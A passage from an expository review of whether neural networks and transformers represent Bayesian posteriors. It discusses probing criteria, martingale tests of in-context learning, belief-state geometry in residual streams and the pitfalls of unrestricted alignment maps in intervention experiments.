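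But probability theory doesn't require a reasoner to discard the evidence. A statistician who keeps the data after calculating a posterior still has the posterior. The earlier machine that counts heads and tails separately is another example. If we interpret it as comparing two coins, it updates exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but it fails the minimality test for that posterior because it also stores the number of tosses.

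A system may also have good reasons to retain information that a particular task doesn't require. A pedestrian who has worked out a car's speed may still want to know its colour, and the visual cortex supplies information for many tasks at once. One could instead require a code to be minimal for all of these tasks together, but an experimenter can't check this without a full list of them. This explanation doesn't apply to Kalburge and Lengyel's networks, each of which had only one task, but it could apply to nearly every brain area and to any large language model.

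Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer language model with random starting weights almost surely gives any two different prompts different internal states at the last position, both before and after ordinary training. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. Taken literally, this means that no such model has a minimal representation of anything, even if it computes perfect posteriors, because its states always retain some trace of the exact wording. That trace may be of no practical use, however. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) observes that the states determine the text but that it is difficult to recover efficiently.

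Minimality therefore has to mean that a probe of a given power cannot recover the input, so whether a representation counts as minimal depends on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when a probe does badly, either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to find it. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has already worked out, and researchers use control tasks to measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own learning. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which tested six language models, a nonlinear probe had the correct colour of an object among its ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but it scored 88% to 98.5% on a control task. Because there were only about eight colours, the probe could score well by learning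 which answers were common.

Kalburge and Lengyel deliberately made their nonlinear probes powerful, and they used the copying network as a control for the posterior probe. The powerful probes make the negative results fairly secure, because an input probe can reconstruct the input only if the information is there. A positive result would be less secure, because it would depend on a probe failing to reconstruct the input, and a better probe might succeed. They acknowledge that the probe's capacity matters, and suggest that if only a very large probe can reconstruct the input, simpler downstream circuits may effectively be unable to use the extra detail.

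The weak criterion is their answer to most of these objections. Under it, the statistician can keep the data, the visual cortex can serve other tasks, and a language model can retain traces of its prompt, as long as the posterior is separately available in a simple form. This requirement seems more reasonable, but it is informative only in some tasks. In cue combination with Poisson neurons, the logarithm of the posterior is already a weighted sum of the input spikes, so a copy of the input passes the linear test. A researcher has to choose a task in which the raw input fails that test, as it did in the coordinate transformation task, and then show that training makes the posterior linearly decodable. Requiring a linear format is also a choice about what counts as simple. Haefner and colleagues' survey of neural codes includes some in which the log posterior is not a linear function of activity,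 and a brain that used one of these could fail the linear test.

Both criteria compare the network with the correct posterior, so the problem of mistaken beliefs returns. A wrong prior does little harm. If a network's prior favors speeds that are too low, a nonlinear probe can learn to correct for this, since the network's posterior still depends on the totals of 10 and 320. A wrong likelihood is more serious. A network that counted each spike from the hearing population twice would hold totals of 12 and 392 and estimate the speed at 32.7. No probe could recover 10 and 320 from these two numbers alone. The network would fail the test of sufficiency even though its posterior was correct under its own model of the world.

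Passing the test also does not show that later computation uses the posterior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that activity may contain information that later computation never uses. For example, if a layer were built to hold the exact posterior but the output unit after it responded only to the posterior's mean, the layer would satisfy the strong criterion, yet the network would behave as though it had no uncertainty. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, a shorter account of the research on the two feedforward tasks, describes its networks as encoding Bayesian posteriors but performing heuristic computations. That description is reasonable, but "heuristic" refers to how the layer transforms its inputs, and the probes do not examine what happens after that layer.

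### Networks with more reason to forget

Some networks do learn to discard information selectively. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. In one task, the network moved through mountainous terrain with only noisy readings of its altitude, so it had to combine many readings to work out where it was. The researchers estimated the mutual information between the network's internal state and the correct posterior over its position. The mutual information rose during training, and networks with more of it generally earned more reward.

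They then added randomly drifting variables that did not affect the reward, along with noisy observations of them. Information about the posterior over these variables fell during training. In a simpler maze task, it kept falling long after the network had learned the best strategy.

This is a step towards minimality, and the pressure to remember useful things over many time steps may produce it. It does not contradict Kalburge and Lengyel's results, because ignoring an irrelevant variable is easier than compressing the evidence about a relevant one. A network could drop the drifting variables and still store its altitude readings one by one. An input probe for the relevant observations would detect this, but measuring mutual information with the posterior would not, because a full record of the readings has as much of it as the posterior itself.

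Changing the training objective may also help. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds a module for predicting future observations to networks trained by reinforcement learning across many related tasks, and compares their internal states directly with the optimal beliefs. When a network has to make predictions, information about the posterior beyond its mean becomes useful. For example, to predict how often a car will be going faster than 35, the network has to distinguish an estimate of 32 based on ten spikes from one based on a thousand.

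## Testing Bayesian claims about transformers

Language models train on this kind of prediction. Most of them are *transformers*, networks that read text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to every possible next token. A transformer's outputs are already probabilities, but that doesn't necessarily make it an easier case than a brain, because in one sense every such predictor is Bayesian, however badly it predicts.

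### A Bayesian reading of any next-token predictor

Suppose a predictor of coin flips gives the first flip a 0.5 probability of landing heads and, after a head, gives a second head a probability of 0.1. Two heads then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and a head followed by a tail has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The conditional probability of a second head given a first is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the predictor's original figure.

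Any predictor can be described as Bayesian. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that a sequence model's predictions determine a unique joint distribution over infinite sequences. Each prediction is a conditional probability under that distribution, so the model always updates correctly relative to it. No evidence could therefore count against the claim that the model is Bayesian, as with the earlier construction that built a generative model out of a system's own rule.

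Adding hidden states doesn't make the claim more substantial. In a *hidden Markov model*, an unobserved state changes at random from step to step, and the probability of emitting each token depends on the state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that such a model can represent any data set of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states.

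A substantive claim has to name a simpler model. One candidate treats the data as *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of coin flips is equivalent to repeated flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Predicting the next flip then means inferring the bias. If all biases are equally probable beforehand, the probability that the next flip is heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1) / (n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule.

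### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a test of this claim that doesn't require knowing the prior. *In-context learning* is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without changes to its connections. If a model treats the examples as exchangeable, its predictions must satisfy the *martingale property*, which means that its present prediction equals the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each outcome.

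After one head, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another. If the next flip is a head, the figure rises to 3/4, and if it is a tail, it falls to 1/2. The average is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The condition resembles the one economists test in people. But a language model outputs its own probability for each outcome, so violations can't be explained away in the way Molavi found.

Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why the martingale property matters. Fifty of the 100 patients have finished the trial, and a company uses a language model to generate plausible results for the rest. If the property fails, the model's prediction for a given patient depends on how many other patients' results it has generated first, even though those generated results add no evidence.

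However, passing the test does not establish exchangeability. For example, a predictor could set its new probability of heads to half the old one plus half the last outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the current probability is p, it becomes p/2 + 1/2 with probability p and p/2 otherwise, which averages to p. The rule therefore passes for every p, but its predictions depend on the order of the flips. Starting from 1/2, a head and then a tail give 3/8, while a tail and then a head give 5/8.

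| Sequence | Probability under Laplace's rule | Probability under the halving rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head, head, tail | 1/12 | 3/64 |
| Head, tail, head | 1/12 | 3/64 |
| Tail, head, head | 1/12 | 5/64 |

A second test is therefore needed, such as reordering the examples to see whether the prediction changes. Another option, which Falck and colleagues used, is to check whether uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks as flips accumulate. They had each model continue the sequence many times and measured how much the frequency of heads varied between continuations. The halving rule would fail this test because, when it generates its own flips, it soon produces only heads or only tails, however many real flips it has seen.

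### What the language models did

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all now generations old. They compared each model's continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. Departures from that range were more common when the models generated 100 more. With numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model departed from Bayesian behavior in at least some settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test that used sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. In the coin task, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian model's should.

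Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the models were not making inferences from an exchangeable model. Suppose someone has seen many heads but expects a fair coin to replace the current one after the next flip. They might put the chance of heads at 90% for the next flip and 50% for the one after, which violates the martingale property but follows Bayes' rule. A model trained on all kinds of text may similarly assign some probability to a list of flips giving way to something else. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by concentrating on short continuations, since a model with a 1% chance of switching to something else at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

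Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples affects language models' predictions, and measure how much this worsens the predictions. Their measure is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, in bits. They prove that a model's average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor is the sum of two parts. One is the excess loss that remains after averaging the model's predictions over all orderings of the examples. The other is the extra loss from using a single ordering instead of the average.

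Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 70% and a model gives 60% for one ordering and 80% for the other. The model's average equals the Bayesian prediction, so the first part is zero. Using one ordering chosen at random adds 0.036 bits of expected log loss per prediction, all of it in the second part.

The phrase "Bayesian in expectation" sets a low standard if it refers only to the first part. Averaged over orderings, any predictor ignores order, and even the halving rule becomes excellent. For 60 heads in 100 flips, its average prediction is 60%, and Laplace's rule gives 59.8%. But on a single ordering of a long series of fair flips, the halving rule loses about 0.44 bits per flip. The important result is therefore that Chlon and colleagues found a small loss on single orderings too. After 256 binary examples, it was 0.020 bits for the language model Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the larger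 Qwen2.5-14B. (They mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions to prevent infinite losses.)

They also traced the effect of order to *positional encoding*, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position. Small transformers they trained without it made the same predictions for every ordering, to within numerical precision.

Unlike most studies of this kind, the one by Chlon and colleagues includes non-Bayesian rivals. The simplest uses the observed frequency of heads as its prediction, so after a single flip that lands heads, it gives the next flip a 100% chance of heads. When there were few examples, Qwen's predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones, but this rival is very weak. Adding one to the counts of heads and tails makes its predictions far more sensible, but also turns it into Laplace's rule, which is Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues found that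 this version fit Qwen's predictions about as well as their own Bayesian reference, which had a slightly different prior.

Their regression task, in which the model sees pairs of numbers and predicts the second number of a new pair, tests the Bayesian account against a better alternative. The alternative fits a line to the examples and attaches the same uncertainty to every prediction, whereas a Bayesian predictor is less certain when there are few examples or the new input is unusual. The two Qwen models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the alternative's in 86% to 95% of cases. This is evidence against the fixed-uncertainty alternative, but the models matched the Bayesian predictions only loosely. After 16 examples with one input variable, Qwen2.5-7B was still 0.47 bits from the Bayesian prediction.

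### Transformers trained on a known process

Nobody knows the process that generates the text language models learn from. Researchers can instead train small transformers on sequences from a process they designed, so the prior and likelihood are fixed before they look at the network.

If training succeeds, the outputs should match Bayesian predictions, because the *posterior predictive distribution* has the lowest possible expected log loss. This distribution averages the predictions for each value of the hidden variable, weighted by that value's posterior probability. For squared error, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) splits a model's expected error into its distance from the Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. Any network that comes close to the minimum loss must therefore give nearly Bayesian answers, regardless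 of how it computes them.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, report some of the closest matches. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The transformer sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, too many for the transformer to memorize. The correct posterior gives each unused output the same probability. After 16 pairs, for example, each of the four remaining outputs has a probability of 25%, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average.

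Someone could get the same highly accurate answers by crossing used outputs off a list and dividing the probability equally among the rest, without considering a distribution over codes. The task guarantees that memorization fails, but it doesn't exclude this simple rule.

In the second, more demanding task, the transformer has to track a hidden Markov model with five states, whose parameters are new for each sequence and appear at its start. After training on sequences of 20 steps, its average error was 0.000075 bits at that length and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. The gradual loss of accuracy suggests that it learned a procedure it could repeat, not a separate answer for each position. However, the training target is given as the next observation in one part of the paper and as the current hidden state in another. If the target was the hidden state, training directly rewarded the transformer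 for outputting the posterior, so it would be less surprising that it did.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the transformer with other networks. An LSTM, an older design that reads sequences one step at a time, matched the transformer on the secret code but had an error of about 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov task. Mamba, a more recent design, did slightly better than a transformer of similar size on that task. These comparisons show which designs learned which tasks, but the study doesn't test a rival non-Bayesian rule, such as predicting from only the last few observations.

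### Two priors for one network

Even when researchers design the training data, more than one prior may be reasonable. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a limited number of tasks drawn from a much larger family. In one setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls. A *memorizing* predictor's prior covers only the urns used in training, while a *generalizing* predictor's covers all possible urns.

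Suppose, for example, that training used only two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the second coin, so it gives another head a probability of 80%. The generalizing predictor, if it starts with a uniform prior over all biases, gives another head a probability of 11/12, or about 92%.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor with few training tasks and like the generalizing predictor with many. With intermediate numbers, they often generalized first and memorized later. Earlier researchers had called the generalizing behaviour non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks used in training. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian under the wider prior, and that we should ask which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian.

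This may look like another prior adjusted to fit the data. But here the task determines both priors, and Wurgaft and colleagues also try to predict when a network will switch between them. They model its output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The log odds in favour of the memorizing one are

γ × N^(1−α) × (difference in loss) − (difference in complexity)

where N is the amount of training, and each predictor's complexity is the length of its compressed code and data, raised to a power β. More training thus favours the predictor with the lower loss, which is the memorizing one. More tasks make that predictor more complex, which delays the switch.

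They fitted only α, β and γ on some of the training conditions, then predicted the networks' outputs in others. In linear regression, the model explained 97% of the variance on average. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network starts memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two switches to memorizing came later than predicted.

This is a real test, since the model could have failed on the new conditions. But it supports only an account of which Bayesian predictor a network resembles, because the main candidates are both Bayesian and the study covers only outputs. The weighted average also differs slightly from what Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone who thought the two priors equally plausible would take ten heads as evidence for the wider one, because ten heads are more probable under it. In the coin example, the weight on the memorizing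 predictor should fall from 50% to 37%, giving a prediction of 87%, whereas a fixed average gives 86%. The difference is small here, but such differences would show whether a network holds uncertainty over the two priors or merely blends their outputs.

Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing predictions can miss differences between beliefs. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that it has either two heads or two tails but not which. Both give the first flip a 50% chance of landing heads. To tell such cases apart, Aswadi and colleagues have the transformer generate many long continuations of a sequence and calculate the frequency of heads in each. If the transformer shared the first person's belief, every continuation would be about half heads, whereas with the second person's belief, each would be all heads or all tails. The distribution of these frequencies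 acts as the network's implied posterior over the coin's bias, or as its implied prior if the prompt is empty.

They tried this on a transformer trained on flips of coins whose biases were all equally likely. The implied prior was close to uniform. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the implied posterior closely followed the correct one, which has a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. They also used the method to confirm that transformers shift between memorizing and generalizing.

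The method gives more information than a single prediction, and Falck and colleagues had used a similar one. But it assumes that the network treats the data as at least approximately exchangeable. Otherwise, the long-run frequency need not correspond to any hidden bias the network is inferring. Applied to the halving rule, the method would yield a firm belief that the coin always lands the same way. It also uses only the network's predictions, joined into longer sequences. Every predictor defines a joint distribution in this way, so the "belief" recovered from that distribution may not correspond to anything in the network's internal activity.

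### Predicting a network's mistakes

A Bayesian predictor with the wrong model makes characteristic mistakes. If a transformer makes the same mistakes in situations that were absent from its training, we can't explain the match by training having pushed its answers towards the optimum. Feder and Urbanke (2026) designed several such tests in *Learning Source Structure*. They calculated what a Bayesian predictor that knew the training process would do, then measured what the transformer did without further training.

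In the main task, each token stands for a pair of settings on two eight-position dials. The dials change independently, and the transformer learns to use this independence. The test then scrambles the labels of the 64 tokens, so the pairs the transformer has learned no longer correspond to independent dials.

A smaller case shows why this causes lasting errors. Suppose each token stands for two bits, and scrambling makes them always equal, with 00 and 11 equally probable. A predictor that is certain the bits are independent learns only that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It gives 00 and 11 a probability of 25% each when the correct figure is 50%, so its log loss stays 1 bit per token above the minimum, however much data it sees. A predictor that counted how often each token occurred would eventually learn the correct probabilities.

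For one version of the full task, Feder and Urbanke calculated that the Bayesian predictor's extra loss would approach 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the predictor's actual extra loss was 2.299 bits, and the transformer's was 2.309.

Another test replaced the rules governing the dials partway through a sequence, without warning. If a Bayesian predictor assumes the rules stay the same, replacing both sets should increase its loss by twice as much as replacing one. At 0.173 bits for one set, this implies about 0.345 for both, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke also compared two transformers trained on coins under different priors, one with only two possible biases and the other with every bias equally probable. On coins with one of those two biases, the narrower prior should reduce the total loss over 256 flips by 2.290 bits, and the measured reduction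 was 2.293.

These results come closest to the transfer tests for people, and they make it hard to argue that the transformers had learned only a table of good answers. Not every network matched the fully informed Bayesian, though. When the assignment of labels to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer networks performed about as well as a Bayesian that didn't use the dials, while eight-layer networks with more training came within 0.003 bits of the fully informed one.

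That comparison is again between two Bayesian predictors, and all the interventions change the data rather than the network. Learned rules that combined counts in the right way could make the same mistakes. To find out whether such a network represents a posterior, we have to examine its internals.

### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues did this for transformers trained on hidden Markov models. One of their examples is a sequence that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence starts has to work it out from the tokens. The observer's probabilities for the possible positions are called a *belief state*.

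| Tokens so far | What the next token could be | Chance that it is 1 | If it is 1, chance of another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the 0, the 1 or the random bit, a third each | 50% | 33% |
| 1, 0 | the 0 or the 1, half each | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | the random bit | 50% | 0% |

The three belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after that. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information it needs later.

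When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. For the process Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and recorded its *residual stream*, the 64 numbers to which each layer adds its results. They then fitted a linear map from these numbers to the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. The map still reproduced it when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they randomly reassigned belief states to inputs, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

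In Mess3, however, belief states that are far apart also have different next-token predictions, so the fractal might reflect only the predictions. A better test uses a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's internal states agreed closely with distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and much less with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This rules out the possibility that the network represents only its next-token prediction. The belief states could not be read from any single layer, only from all the layers together.

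*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* later used the same approach on more realistic documents, with a noisier result. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the task with three bits and has no linear representation of the belief states. A network may therefore predict perfectly without the linear representation that training happened to produce.

Shai and colleagues fix the process and the correct belief states in advance, and they allow only a linear interpretation map. But their study shows only that the belief states can be decoded. They say they did not test whether the network uses these states for Bayesian updating.

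Other researchers have removed or disabled parts of networks. Agarwal and colleagues found that removing any layer from their secret-code transformer made its errors more than ten times larger. For hidden Markov sequences, they disabled attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens, in the top two layers. This had little effect on the error at 20 steps but raised it to 1.79 bits at 50 steps. These parts are clearly necessary, but removing them doesn't tell us what they represent.

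Chlon and colleagues came closer to testing a particular quantity. A linear probe recovered the number of ones and the total number of tokens almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity. They took two prompts with different counts and copied a small part of the activity from one into the other. This reproduced 85% to 88% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions, while copying randomly chosen parts of the same size had almost no effect. The model evidently uses this activity to make its predictions.

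The counts are sufficient for the posterior, but the observed-frequency rule also uses them. The experiment shows which information the network uses, but we have to look at its predictions to tell whether it uses Laplace's rule or a cruder one.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

Experiments that copy activity between inputs can avoid the problem of decodability only if the investigator can't choose freely which part of the activity to copy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common version of the method, in which researchers propose that a network follows some algorithm and use an *alignment map* to translate the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable's value with its value from another input, translate back, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's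 would.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions this test succeeds for any network paired with any algorithm that performs the same task. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states in the network, which Nikolaou and colleagues found to be almost always true of language models.

An intervention can seem to confirm that a layer represents a quantity it hasn't computed. Suppose a network reads three coin flips and predicts the fourth by Laplace's rule, and one of its layers only copies the three flips. Each sequence has its own state in that layer, so we can write a table that labels every state with its number of heads. To test whether the layer represents this number, we change it from two to three by looking up a state that leads to the network's answer for three heads and putting the layer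 in that state. The output changes exactly as it would if the layer represented the number of heads, even though we counted the heads ourselves when we wrote the table.

The map can even make up for a network's inability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues aligned language models that had random weights with an algorithm for working out which of two people a sentence is about to name. The models could not do this task, but the test still succeeded 100% of the time.

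An unrestricted choice of either the generative model or the alignment map is enough to make a Bayesian description fit. An investigator can keep the reading of the internal states and adjust the prior and likelihood until those states count as posteriors, or keep the prior and likelihood and adjust the reading through the alignment map. Training a transformer on a known process fixes the generative model but leaves the alignment map free, so finding the correct posterior in the network may still mean nothing.

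Most researchers limit the second freedom by requiring the map to be linear. That excludes the table in the example above, since a linear map can't assign labels to states one by one when there are many more states than dimensions. But the hand-built transformer shows that a network can do a task without encoding its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linearity requirement, we have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They add that these tests mean little without an assumption about how networks encode information. Testing the map on sequences not used to fit it also helps, because a table has no entries for new states.

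An investigator could combine these precautions in a test on the repeating pattern of 0, 1 and a random bit. After fitting a linear map on some sequences, the investigator would take a network that has read 1, 0 and change its internal state to the one the map assigns to 0, 1. The next prediction should stay at 50%. If the next token is then 1, the chance of another 1 should be zero, instead of the 50% expected without the intervention. A network that stores only its next prediction would not show this difference. The experiment might fail because a transformer can look back at the original tokens and recompute the old belief, so the investigator would also have to prevent that.
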